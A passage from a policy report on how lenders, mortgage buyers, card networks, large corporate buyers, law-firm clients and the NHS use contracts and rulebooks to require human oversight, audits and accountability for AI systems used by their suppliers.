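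A lender that wants to copy this approach could also use a checklist from Swiss Sustainable Finance, which suggests applying it to loan recipients, among others. These tools help a lender ask better questions, but they don't bind the borrower until the loan agreement refers to the borrower's answers.

### What the Equator Principles suggest

The Equator Principles are the best-known case of private banks adopting common lending conditions. Ten banks launched them in 2003 for large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines, with IFC's standards as the benchmark. More than 100 private banks have signed up, according to Inclusive Development International's *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation*.

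A bank that follows the principles sorts projects into three categories by potential harm. For the riskier projects, the borrower assesses the effects, consults the people affected and draws up a plan to limit the damage. The loan agreement contains covenants to follow the plan and report on it, and an independent consultant may check the reports. If the borrower breaches them, the bank works with it to fix the breach and keeps the right to call an event of default. The claims company's covenant would work the same way.

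Researchers have had trouble showing how much the principles changed lending. In a 2007 article in World Development, Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam compared banks that had adopted them with banks that had not, and found that the adopters were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies. But banks that already had stronger policies were probably more willing to sign, so the comparison can't show that signing changed their loans. Researchers can't measure the effect from banks' public reports either, because these mainly count the deals that went ahead in each category. They would also need data on the projects that banks refused or altered and the covenants that borrowers breached.

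The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States shows how a shared standard can fall short. Many of its lenders had signed the principles when the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's protests drew worldwide attention in 2016. At the time, the principles largely let lenders treat compliance with local law as sufficient for projects in rich countries. ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline opened that year. The banks later tightened the rule.

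An AI version would start with some disadvantages. Dams and pipelines need a lot of money, which lenders pay out in stages, so they can inspect the work before each payment. But a company can replace its reviewers with software using money it already has. For dams and pipelines, bankers could also use IFC's detailed standards and hire experienced environmental consultants, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate human oversight of a claims system.

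Common conditions stop borrowers from playing one lender off against another only if enough lenders take part. In early 2024 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the Equator Principles. A similar agreement on AI would be hard to start in the United States without those four banks.

### What fair-banking policy leaves lenders free to require

US policy has also turned against banks that refuse customers for reasons other than financial risk. In August 2025 President Trump signed a fair banking order that calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It targets banks that turn customers away for their political or religious beliefs, or for lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It also covers worse terms, so a bank can't avoid it by approving the loan and adding a punitive covenant.

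The order told regulators to stop using reputation risk, the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad, as a reason to criticise banks. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to make that change permanent for their own examiners. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that nine large banks had restricted certain lawful industries or put them through extra reviews between 2020 and 2023. Extra scrutiny of a whole industry can therefore attract criticism even when the bank eventually lends.

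Some states have similar laws. A 2023 Florida law treats it as an unsafe practice for a financial institution to deny service over a factor that isn't "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based".

A bank can still ask the claims company who checks its refusals. Bad refusals could end contracts that the company depends on for income, and the bank can estimate that loss. The bank would be well placed to defend its questions if it asked them of every borrower with similar risks, recorded how a failure could affect repayment, and set a numerical test. A score for catching planted errors fits Florida's wording much better than a promise to use AI responsibly.

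A bank would have a weaker case for refusing to lend to any company that sells AI companions or military AI because the bank's managers disapproved of the business. It would also struggle to defend a covenant that protected only outsiders. If the claims company had ten-year contracts that the insurers couldn't cancel, and patients had no practical way to sue, wrong refusals would hurt the patients just as much, but the bank would have trouble showing any risk to its loan.

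Private credit funds have more freedom, since bank examiners don't supervise them. A fund could require human reviewers for any lawful reason. But its investors mostly want to be repaid with interest, so it has little reason to demand oversight that doesn't make repayment more likely.

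## Can mortgage buyers and payment networks set rules for AI?

A company that dislikes one lender's covenant can look for another lender, but it has far less choice when everyone who wants access to a market must follow the same rules. US mortgage lenders face this constraint with Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, and online shops face it with Visa and Mastercard.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy home loans from lenders, which gives the lenders cash for new loans. The two companies then bundle the loans into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Together they back roughly half of US home-loan debt. Lenders that sell to them must follow their guides, as must servicers, the companies that collect monthly payments and deal with borrowers who fall behind. Both companies' guides began to cover AI in 2026. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*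 describes the new rules as a direct condition on a lender's ability to sell its loans.

### What the two rulebooks require

Freddie Mac announced its AI rules in *Bulletin 2025-16* in December 2025, and they took effect on March 3, 2026. Lenders must show that their processes for managing AI risks are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively", according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Freddie Mac took that wording almost unchanged from a voluntary framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023, and made that part of the framework a condition of doing business.

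Fannie Mae set out its rules in a two-page letter, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which took effect on August 6. The table compares the letter's April text with Freddie Mac's rules, as Best Law Firms and Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* describe them.

| | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
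| **Who answers for the AI** | Senior managers approve the policies; lenders separate conflicting duties | At least one owner, who reviews the policies every year |
| **Monitoring** | Bias, worsening performance and security threats | Whatever suits the lender's own risk tolerance |
| **Audits** | Regular internal and external audits | None specified |
| **Suppliers' AI** | Lender remains responsible | Controls at least as protective as the lender's own |
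| **Disclosure on request** | AI used, reasons and safeguards | Types of AI, purpose, manner of use and safeguards |
| **Losses from AI** | Lender covers Freddie Mac's losses | No separate AI term; general sanctions apply |
| **Human review of decisions** | None reported | None |

Fannie Mae updated its letter on October 21, but its public list of notices, *Servicing Policy Communications*, gives no details of the change. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter 26-05* (2026) extends the framework to lenders that finance apartment buildings, from the end of October. Freddie Mac acted first for these lenders too. The contents page of its *Multifamily Seller/Servicer Guide* (2025) lists a section on AI, dated December 2024, that covers legal compliance and liability for losses.

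Under either rulebook, a lender could let software refuse applicants without anyone looking at their files, if the lender had proper policies and obeyed the law. The NIST framework calls for organisations to define and document human oversight. Freddie Mac could have used that wording, but the lawyers' summaries of Freddie Mac's rules don't mention any such duty. A lender's own policies may still require human review. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) tells loan officers that document analysis and underwriting support may require it.

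Freddie Mac's audits don't ensure that a lender's AI model is accurate. Cooley reports that lenders must measure themselves against NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, which deal mainly with information security. An auditor could confirm that nobody had tampered with the model without checking whether it reads payslips correctly. Freddie Mac's separate requirement that lenders monitor performance is more useful, but its value depends on whether they compare the model's results with the right answers.

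The rules give small lenders bargaining power they lacked on their own, because a supplier can't easily ignore a question that every customer must be able to answer. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) predicts that lenders will demand contractual proof of compliance from their suppliers. KPMG sells compliance services, so it has an interest in that forecast, but some early evidence supports it. National Mortgage Professional reports that TRUE, a mortgage technology company, published a guide to tracing a borrower's information from the original document through AI processing and human review.

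### Sanctions that favour some mistakes over others

Fannie Mae can punish a lender with fees, extra reporting, demands for cash collateral, suspension, an order to buy back loans and, as the final step, termination, according to its *Lender Breach of Contract* (2020). It usually gives notice and a chance to respond, according to its *Sanctions, Suspensions, and Terminations* (2016), but it can skip both. It can also suspend a lender indefinitely until the lender meets a condition, and it gives hiring more staff as an example. Fannie Mae could therefore make a careless lender employ reviewers even though the AI letter doesn't mention them, but no such case has become public.

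Buy-backs may encourage human review more than the AI rules do. Suppose a lender's software overstates the income of 100 borrowers, each with a $300,000 loan, and Fannie Mae makes the lender buy the loans back. If the lender can resell them for only 85 percent of their value, it loses $4.5 million. Having employees check the income figures on all 20,000 of its loans, at $30 each, would cost $600,000. If the employees would catch the error, the checks save money on average when the chance of such a failure is above about 13 percent.

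But that calculation gives the lender a reason to check approvals, not refusals. If the software understates someone's income and refuses them, Fannie Mae has no loan to return. The letter covers AI used to service Fannie Mae's loans and to make loans that it buys or guarantees, which, read literally, excludes refused applications. In practice the same software handles approvals and refusals, so a lender's policies will cover both. Fair-lending law also protects refused applicants, and Freddie Mac's loss-sharing term could make a lender pay if an applicant also sued Freddie Mac. Still, a lender that assigns reviewers to the decisions that could lose it the most money will have them look for applicants it should have refused.

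### How a card network's rule reaches a website

Visa and Mastercard enforce their rules on shops through acquirers, the banks that collect shops' card payments. A shop normally has an agreement with an acquirer, often through a processor such as Stripe, and no contract with the card network. The acquirer's licence from the network requires it to make its shops follow the network's rules. If a shop breaks them, the network can fine the acquirer, which passes on the fine or drops the shop. The acquirer may also have to put the shop on a list that other acquirers check before taking on a customer. An entry on Mastercard's list lasts five years, so a dropped shop may struggle to find another bank.

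The networks' best-known content rules concern pornography. Since October 2021 Mastercard has required acquirers to make sure that adult sites check the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints within seven business days. This rule comes closer to human oversight than anything in the two mortgage rulebooks, though a site can use software for part of the review. The rule fits AI images badly, because a face invented by a model belongs to no one whose identity a site could check, and a real person whose face appears in a fake image never agreed to be in it.

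Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures, came into conflict with this system in 2025. Its users could make explicit images, and many of the models reproduced real people's faces. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of real people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total, and almost all of them depicted women.

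In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and tightened its rules on images of real people. It still allowed other explicit content, and its card processor objected. In May, Civitai told users that card payments would stop on May 23. It said users had done nothing to cause this and that the processor was unwilling to support AI-generated explicit material, even where it was legal and moderated.

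Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and other payment methods. Within days it banned all models and images depicting real people, explicit or not. It cited new laws and said the payment companies it was negotiating with required the change. It later brought back card payments for a version of the service limited to non-explicit images.

Pressure from the payment companies achieved a lot. Civitai banned real people's likenesses, which it had resisted doing while it could still take cards, and the ban removed a large source of abusive images. But the site kept its explicit content and charged for it another way. The pressure also concerned what the site published, and it is unclear whether anyone asked how many people moderated the images or how often they missed something.

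It is also hard to tell who made the decision. A processor may be applying a network's rule, its bank's interpretation of that rule or its own preference. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, had the same problem in July 2025 when it withdrew some adult games. Valve said its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game. Both statements can be true, so a developer still can't tell which company to persuade.

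### When an AI agent does the shopping

Card networks also decide how an AI agent can pay. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, work similarly. The user registers a card with the agent, and the network replaces the card number with a substitute, called a token, that works only for that agent. The user then gives an instruction, such as "buy running shoes for up to $150", and confirms it with a passkey, typically by fingerprint or face. When the agent tries to pay, the network can refuse the purchase if it doesn't match the instruction.

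In March 2026, Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a record it developed with Google. It links the user's identity, the instruction and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant file, which the shop and the banks can consult in a dispute. Under these schemes, a person still gives approval, but it may be for a general instruction hours before the purchase. The spending limit then replaces a second check by the person.

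An agent limited to $150 per purchase could still spend $1,500 by buying ten pairs of shoes separately, so a user also needs to limit its total spending.

If the agent tries to buy shoes for $180, which is over the limit, the network should decline the payment, and nobody loses anything. If the payment goes through by mistake, the record gives the user good evidence for a refund, and the banks, the shop and the agent's developer have to use their contracts and the network's rules to settle who pays. If the agent buys shoes for $140 in the wrong size, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered within the limit. The user probably bears the loss unless the shop accepts returns or the developer offers compensation. Neither network appears to have published a general rule that makes the developer pay.

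Under US law, users may be liable for more of an AI agent's purchases than they expect. The law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. The official commentary on debit payments is stricter, making a customer who lets someone use a card fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary gives a relative and a co-worker as examples of such a person, and whether an AI agent also counts is unsettled. If it does, a detailed record of consent could help the bank more than the customer, because it proves that the customer gave the agent access.

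Several US banks have blocked customers from giving Meta's Muse agent access to their accounts, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Non-Agency U/W, Borrower Retention, AI Governance Tools; Conventional News*. Banks have a decent case for blocking it, because an agent that logs in as the customer bypasses the token and the spending limit. Blocking it also protects a bank's own app from a competitor.

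### Should private rulebooks have this much power?

Critics say the card networks make public policy without any of the usual safeguards. No legislature voted to ban lawful AI images, and Civitai couldn't ask a court to review the decision as it could have with a government order. Most businesses can't realistically leave the networks, since Visa and Mastercard handle the large majority of card payments in the United States and Europe outside domestic card schemes. A bank that fears a fine also has good reason to read a vague rule broadly, so a site can lose the ability to accept card payments over material the network would have allowed.

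Defenders of the networks reply that a company shouldn't have to help sell something it considers harmful, and may be liable if it does. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Visa over payments it processed for the owner of Pornhub, which had hosted a sexual video of a 13-year-old girl. Payment networks can also act faster than legislatures. Women whose faces appeared in Civitai's models had waited years for a law, but the site banned those models within days of losing its card payments.

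That reply is strong for fake sexual images of real people, which many legislatures have also decided to ban. It is much weaker for lawful images of invented adults, where the harm is disputed and the networks have no special expertise. US fair-banking policy already discourages banks from refusing lawful businesses on such grounds.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are easier to hold to account. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), has also controlled them since the 2008 financial crisis, so lenders can take complaints to a public body. FHFA's *AB 2022-02* (2022) set out how the two companies should manage their own AI four years before Fannie Mae wrote to its lenders. Fannie Mae published its rules and gave lenders 120 days to prepare, while Civitai's customers had a few days.

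Card networks could copy much of this without giving up the right to refuse a business. They could publish their rules for AI services, require the acquiring bank to tell a shop it drops which rule it broke, and let the shop appeal to someone outside that bank. Urgent cases, such as child abuse material, would still need an immediate cut-off, with the appeal afterwards.

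## What do large companies outside banking require of their suppliers?

Large companies that set AI conditions for their suppliers mostly ask them to answer a questionnaire or sign a declaration, and sometimes to provide a certificate. Microsoft's published requirements are unusually detailed. Its suppliers must name the people responsible for an AI system and plan how to switch it off, but Microsoft does not require a person to review the system's decisions.

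Other companies ask for less. Dubai Holding's *Service Provider Due Diligence Guidance* tells suppliers whose services rely on AI to describe what the AI does, state whether it learns from the customer's data and give details of any human oversight. A supplier with no oversight can say so, and Dubai Holding must then decide whether to buy anyway.

A schedule attached to the contract binds the supplier more firmly. In *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, Lutz, Rubin and colleagues (2024) offer model terms for businesses that spend heavily on AI. They wrote the terms in coordination with an American Bar Association task force and recommend them only as far as "practicable and commercially reasonable", so they don't expect every customer to get them. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) reports that some agreements provide for audits or compliance certificates, while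 suppliers may prefer to divide responsibility by who controls each part of the process.

### Who must comply with Microsoft's AI rules?

Microsoft's programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. A new supplier can't start work until it has completed the compliance steps, according to the programme's home page, *SSPA*.

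Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) divides AI suppliers into two groups. "Publishers" develop or control AI systems that they provide to Microsoft. "Deployers" install, integrate or run AI systems as part of a service, whoever built them. A company that hosts a customer-service chatbot for Microsoft is a deployer. A consultant who uses a chatbot to draft a report for Microsoft doesn't fit neatly into either group, although the programme covers suppliers that use AI in their work. Microsoft should make clear that the AI rules apply to such a consultant if it wants to avoid a report like Deloitte's.

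Each year the supplier has 90 days to declare that it meets the requirements. If it misses the deadline, its status turns from green to red and Microsoft stops processing new orders for the work the programme covers. The staff who run the programme cannot grant extensions. Microsoft's purchasing software checks the supplier's status before any work goes ahead, whereas a lender has to decide whether to act on a breach and will often waive it. But the automatic penalty is only for missing paperwork, so a supplier that declares on time stays green even if its reviewers are careless, unless someone looks further.

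Microsoft can check further by asking a supplier for evidence, and it may change the supplier's status to red if the supplier fails to provide it. AI suppliers must also have an outside party confirm every year that they meet the AI requirements.

### What the AI requirements contain

The current version took effect at the end of March 2026. In it, Microsoft (2026) sets 13 requirements for AI systems. Several of them support human oversight by making the supplier:

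- plan how to turn features off and return to an earlier version, and state how long each would take;
- name a person or team responsible for compliance, and assign responsibility for running and overseeing the system;
- define acceptable error rates for each intended use, including false positives and false negatives;
- document the design features that discourage automation bias;
- list the events it will monitor, how often it will review them and how quickly it will resolve problems.

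These requirements are more specific than a promise of "responsible AI", and an assessor can check whether each document exists. But Microsoft lets the supplier set most of the numbers. For example, a supplier whose system handles 2,000 refund requests a day could meet the requirement to state a shutdown time by saying it needs three days. In that time, 6,000 more customers could get a faulty decision.

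Microsoft's glossary defines three kinds of human oversight. In the first, people can intervene in each decision. In the second, they can intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation. In the third, they can supervise its overall activity and decide when to use it. These descriptions follow the English wording of an earlier version (Microsoft, 2024). The supplier chooses the category. Even the strictest refers to a "capacity" to intervene, so it doesn't require anyone to examine each decision.

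In the current version, the defined term appears only in the glossary, not in any of the numbered requirements. Microsoft could fix this with one sentence requiring suppliers to state which kind of oversight each system has and how they test it.

The latest revision also removed some protections. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide from a firm that assesses suppliers, reports that Microsoft dropped its requirements for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and for identifying groups of people for whom the system might work badly. A new rule bans prohibited AI practices in work for Microsoft. The 2024 version asked suppliers to document how the general public could submit feedback, but the current one asks for a feedback process without mentioning the public. This is a loss because a member of the public may be the first to notice a fault, for example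 when a supplier's chatbot wrongly refuses them a refund.

Microsoft's terms would also do little to extend human oversight requirements to its suppliers' own AI vendors. When a supplier buys AI from another company, the terms require their signed agreement to cover data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response, but not human oversight.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

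Microsoft lets a supplier either get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or pay an independent assessor to check its compliance with Microsoft's own AI requirements. Since the March revision, both publishers and deployers have had this choice.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks whether it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The auditor returns regularly for follow-up audits. The certificate covers the management system and doesn't approve any particular AI product.

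The standard lists controls. The organisation decides which ones it needs and must justify leaving any out. The guidance on those controls suggests measures such as human reviewers with authority to override the system, but an organisation can decide that its use of AI doesn't need them.

Suppose a certified company uses software to screen job applications, and its procedure requires a recruiter to read every application the software marks for rejection. The auditor can check that the procedure exists, that the recruiters were trained and that a sample of files carries their signatures. These checks would probably catch a company that had invented the procedure for a sales brochure. But the auditor doesn't normally plant wrong rejections among the files, so the certificate can't show that recruiters notice mistakes. The company might still have earned the certificate if it had decided that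 no recruiter was necessary and documented its reasons.

The certificate's scope also matters, because a company can certify one part of its business and sell a service from another. Microsoft warns suppliers not to submit a security certificate that covers only a data centre, but its guide has no similar warning about ISO/IEC 42001. A customer should therefore read the scope statement and ask for the list of controls the supplier left out.

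An assessment against Microsoft's own requirements is better matched to what Microsoft wants to know. The assessor's letter must contain no reservations, and the supplier must fix every problem before submitting it. This gives suppliers a strong reason to make repairs, but Microsoft cannot tell from the letter whether a company passed easily or had a stop control that failed until the week before. The supplier also pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that Facebook had with its privacy auditor, although Microsoft sets minimum qualifications for assessors.

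### How clients instruct their law firms

Companies that buy legal work often set conditions for it in outside counsel guidelines, which also cover matters such as fees and staffing. A client can ban AI, require the law firm to get the client's consent before using it, or require a lawyer to check the output. Most clients keep their guidelines private, so it is hard to tell how common each approach is.

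A ban on AI is hard to enforce because ordinary legal research and word-processing software now includes it. In a 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, about seven in ten corporate legal departments didn't know whether their outside law firms used generative AI. Requiring firms to get the client's consent would at least make them disclose their use. But a client that consents once, for all work and all tools, learns little about who checks which work.

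Lawyers already have a professional duty to check their work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in July 2024 that lawyers must review AI output, and that how much review is needed depends on the tool and the task. It also advised them to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and said a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough to obtain that consent.

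A client can use its instructions to define the checks it requires and to add a simpler remedy. For example, it could require a named lawyer to open every case that a brief cites, and refuse to pay for a brief that cites an invented case. It wouldn't need to persuade a court or a disciplinary body that the lawyer had been incompetent.

The client usually pays for this checking. If a brief cites 60 cases and each takes five minutes to check, the work takes five hours and costs $2,000 at $400 an hour. The bar association's opinion allows lawyers to charge for time spent reviewing AI output, so the review may appear as a line on the client's bill. If the bill shows only ten minutes for those 60 cases, the client has reason to suspect that they weren't checked properly. Most buyers of AI don't get that kind of warning. Under a fixed fee, the firm bears the cost and has a reason to hurry, and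 the client may never see the hours.

The law firm is also a customer, so if its client wants to know which documents an AI tool used, the firm needs that information from the tool's supplier. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers lawyers sample wording on human oversight and explainability because many of them treat suppliers' agreements as non-negotiable. It also says that a firm that can't negotiate may have to consider how much risk it will tolerate. A large corporation can therefore impose a condition on its law firm that the firm can't impose on its own supplier.

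### Standard clauses for private buyers

The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, has published sample clauses for companies that want to negotiate. Its *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) contains a version favouring the supplier for off-the-shelf products and a version favouring the customer for custom systems.

| | Version favouring the supplier | Version favouring the customer |
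|---|---|---|
| **Stop control** | Supplier may stop the system when reasonably necessary, without a refund | System must stop immediately when the customer asks |
| **Logs** | Supplier decides | Supplier must record what the contract lists |
| **Explanations** | None | Reasons for an output and its main factors, on request |
| **Audit** | Supplier may audit the customer | Both sides cooperate in an audit of the system |
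| **Quality** | System works materially as specified | System is also fit for purpose |
| **Human oversight** | Customer promises it whenever the system is in use | Customer promises the level set in a schedule |

In both versions the customer, not the supplier, promises human oversight. This makes sense when the customer's own staff use the system, but the version favouring the supplier is very broad. If a shop's AI fraud detector runs with nobody watching it at 3 a.m., the shop has arguably broken its contract, and the supplier can use that against it in a dispute. The drafters suggest it may be better to describe the oversight in a user manual or schedule.

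An optional clause on missing records may be the most useful one for a customer. If the supplier doesn't keep the agreed logs, the law firm or court deciding the dispute would presume whatever the logs would have helped to prove, unless the supplier can show otherwise. The customer must still prove that the fault caused its loss. The clause weakens the incentive Arlen described to avoid creating evidence, because missing records can hurt the supplier too.

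Under the Society for Computers & Law's 2024 supplement, *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, the supplier of a high-risk system promises that people can effectively oversee it and that its oversight tools meet Article 14 of the AI Act. The supplement also offers a shorter alternative, in which the supplier promises only to comply with all the obligations in the Act "applicable to" it. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, a supplier that signed the shorter clause could argue that Article 14 doesn't yet apply to it. The longer clause names Article 14 as the standard the tools must meet, so the customer has a much better case for demanding them now.

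The World Economic Forum's 2023 guidelines for private companies, which it wrote with the procurement firm GEP, help a buyer work out its business case, data needs and ethical risks before it chooses a supplier. A company could use them to decide whether it needs a reviewer, but it would still need a contract term to get one. The company could also borrow wording from GSA's clause for federal suppliers, such as the seven-day deadline for reporting weakened safeguards.

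### What counts as good industry practice?

Many of the Society's customer-friendly clauses require "Good Industry Practice", for example in explaining outputs, testing for discrimination and writing the user manual. The Society leaves the definition of that term blank, and warns in its notes that the standard is hard to apply to AI and needs specific requirements alongside it.

Sanchez-Graells, in *More model contractual AI clauses*, calls this definition the clauses' Achilles heel. A supplier could accept every customer-friendly clause and then weaken them all by proposing an undemanding definition. The customer would also struggle to monitor compliance if the chosen standard let the supplier assess itself. He wants outside standards to settle the definition, as he does for the EU's model clauses.

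He is right about explanations, which reviewers need in order to spot mistakes. In an older trade, a court could ask experienced practitioners what a competent supplier would have done. But with AI agents, two experts could honestly disagree about whether a competent supplier logs every step or only the result.

His criticism applies less directly to the clauses on the stop control, logs and human oversight, because they don't use the phrase. They depend on schedules that the customer and supplier must fill in. A customer with technical staff can write "the system stops within 60 seconds" without waiting for the industry to agree. One without such staff may leave the schedule empty, as with the annexes to the EU's model clauses.

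### Who has the stronger hand?

Microsoft can impose its terms because suppliers want its business. Its requirements override a conflicting contract unless the contract identifies the provision that replaces them. A powerful AI developer might negotiate such a provision without outsiders knowing. Most customers buy AI on terms closer to the supplier's standard contract.

The best published figures on those terms come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses its data to show that 88 percent of AI suppliers cap their own liability, compared with 81 percent of subscription software companies. Only 38 percent cap the customer's liability, compared with 44 percent for subscription software. The terms favor AI suppliers, as the article says, but the differences from subscription software are only six or seven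 percentage points, so AI suppliers seem to have inherited most of their advantage from the software industry.

The size of the cap matters as much as its existence. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* notes that most subscription software contracts limit liability to 12 months of fees. Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a service that screens job applicants, and the supplier's staff are meant to check rejections. If the staff stop checking and the retailer pays $3 million to settle a discrimination claim, it can recover at most $200,000 under a 12-month cap, unless the contract exempts such claims from it. If proper checking costs the supplier $300,000 a year, then, leaving aside lost customers, it is cheaper to skip the checks and pay the $200,000, even if the supplier is certain to be caught once a year.

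These figures don't show what customers win when they negotiate. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) studied ordinary commercial contracts with a better method, comparing 880 suppliers' forms and 117 customers' forms with 289 negotiated agreements. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of clauses on human oversight of AI. TermScout doesn't yet score AI clauses because it has no settled benchmark for them.

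AI developers often demand more human oversight from their customers than their customers demand from them. OpenAI tells users in its terms to check output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions that reach consumers, in fields such as law, health care and insurance. These rules can protect the public, and they also help the developer argue that a harmful mistake was the customer's fault. The developer can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but it is unlikely to find out, because the review happens in the customer's office and isn't recorded in the model's logs.

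## Which sectors adopted these requirements first, and why?

A sector can adopt requirements for human oversight of AI in three steps. First, someone publishes guidance on how people in that sector should check or supervise AI. Next, suppliers have to accept a binding requirement to win or keep business. Finally, a gatekeeper enforces it by turning a supplier away, penalising it or demanding a correction.

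The table lists the earliest documented case at each step. It includes audit rights, testing and monitoring as well as human review, because almost no sector has published a binding rule on it.

| Sector | Guidance published | Binding on suppliers | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | 2012: US directive on human judgment in the use of weapons | No published contract term | None public |
| **Public administration** | 2018: Amsterdam's terms for buying algorithms | April 2020: Canadian departments must keep rights to test and audit the systems they buy | None public |
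| **Banking** | November 2018: Singapore's principles for AI in finance | By 2024: audit and notice terms at some Singapore banks | None public |
| **Legal services** | August 2019: American Bar Association resolution | May 2023: one Texas judge's rule; clients' terms undated | June 2023: fine by a New York court |
| **Health care** | 2020: NHS guide for buyers of AI | June 2025: NHS conditions for AI note-taking tools | Early 2026: Medicare's demands to WISeR companies |
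| **Education** | 2021: British framework for schools and colleges | No published contract term | Unclear: Los Angeles switched off a chatbot in June 2024 |
| **Mortgage lending** | February 2022: regulator's advice to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | March 2026: Freddie Mac's AI rules | None public |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as AI. US banking agencies' 2011 guidance on the risks of faulty models covered models that banks buy, but it wasn't written for AI. Singapore's 2018 principles were written for AI, and they made financial firms responsible for AI from outside companies as well as their own.

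All the dated entries after 2019 in the legal row come from courts, which can refuse a lawyer's filing but aren't customers. In May 2023 a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI in a filing, or that a person had checked any AI-generated text. The New York fine a few weeks later, for a brief with invented cases, enforced lawyers' ordinary duty to check their work.

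WISeR could also go in either of two rows, since a government agency is buying medical reviews. Placing it under public administration would give that sector its only case of enforcement, although the agency's letters to the companies don't show that it enforced the rule requiring clinicians to review denials.

### The NHS and AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, and often a letter. England's National Health Service (NHS) has published more about its conditions for these tools than most buyers publish about their conditions for any AI. NHS England published the first version on April 27, 2025, in *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

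Six weeks later NHS England, which leads the service, turned advice into an order. Its national chief clinical information officer told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written for the committees that represent family doctors, summarises those standards. A supplier had to pass security tests, register its product as a medical device and show evidence of benefits in real NHS use. Users had to check that the output was accurate. Anyone who used a non-compliant product was liable for it.

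The order was addressed to NHS bodies, but a supplier that ignored it risked losing their business. T-Pro, which sells a scribe, published a letter saying that it met or exceeded all the requirements, but also that its registration as a medical device, one of those requirements, was still under way. A doctor who relied on the first statement could have bought a product that the order said to avoid.

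Essex LMC also drafted a letter that doctors can send to suppliers to ask how long they keep recordings, how they secure them and which certificates they hold. The letter leaves out how often the scribe makes mistakes and how the screen helps a doctor find them, which matter more for oversight.

### What the NHS register checks

In January 2026 NHS England published a register of 19 suppliers of ambient voice technology (HTN, *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*, 2026). By October 8 it listed 30 (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

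Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026). NHS England asks them for a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias; evidence of benefits in the NHS; and a video of up to three minutes on each function. Officials check that the submission is complete and comment on the videos, but they don't endorse the product. Each hospital or practice still has to decide whether the product is safe.

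The register lists companies that have submitted their documents, which is useful because 200 hospitals don't each have to ask for the same ones. But a busy buyer could easily mistake it for a list of approved products. Optum (EMIS), one of the original 19 suppliers, was no longer on the list in October. NHS England gave no reason on the list, so Optum's absence isn't evidence of enforcement.

Even a government's recommendation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes recommended by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The auditor reviewed tests based on two simulated consultations, which are too few to estimate an error rate but do show that the province's selection process let serious faults through.

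### Lighter regulation, heavier reliance on the doctor

On July 29, 2026, the UK's medical devices regulator relaxed its position. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explains that some products that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment still are. A scribe sold for administrative notes still counts as a device if it can also suggest diagnoses, according to an example from the regulator cited in Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

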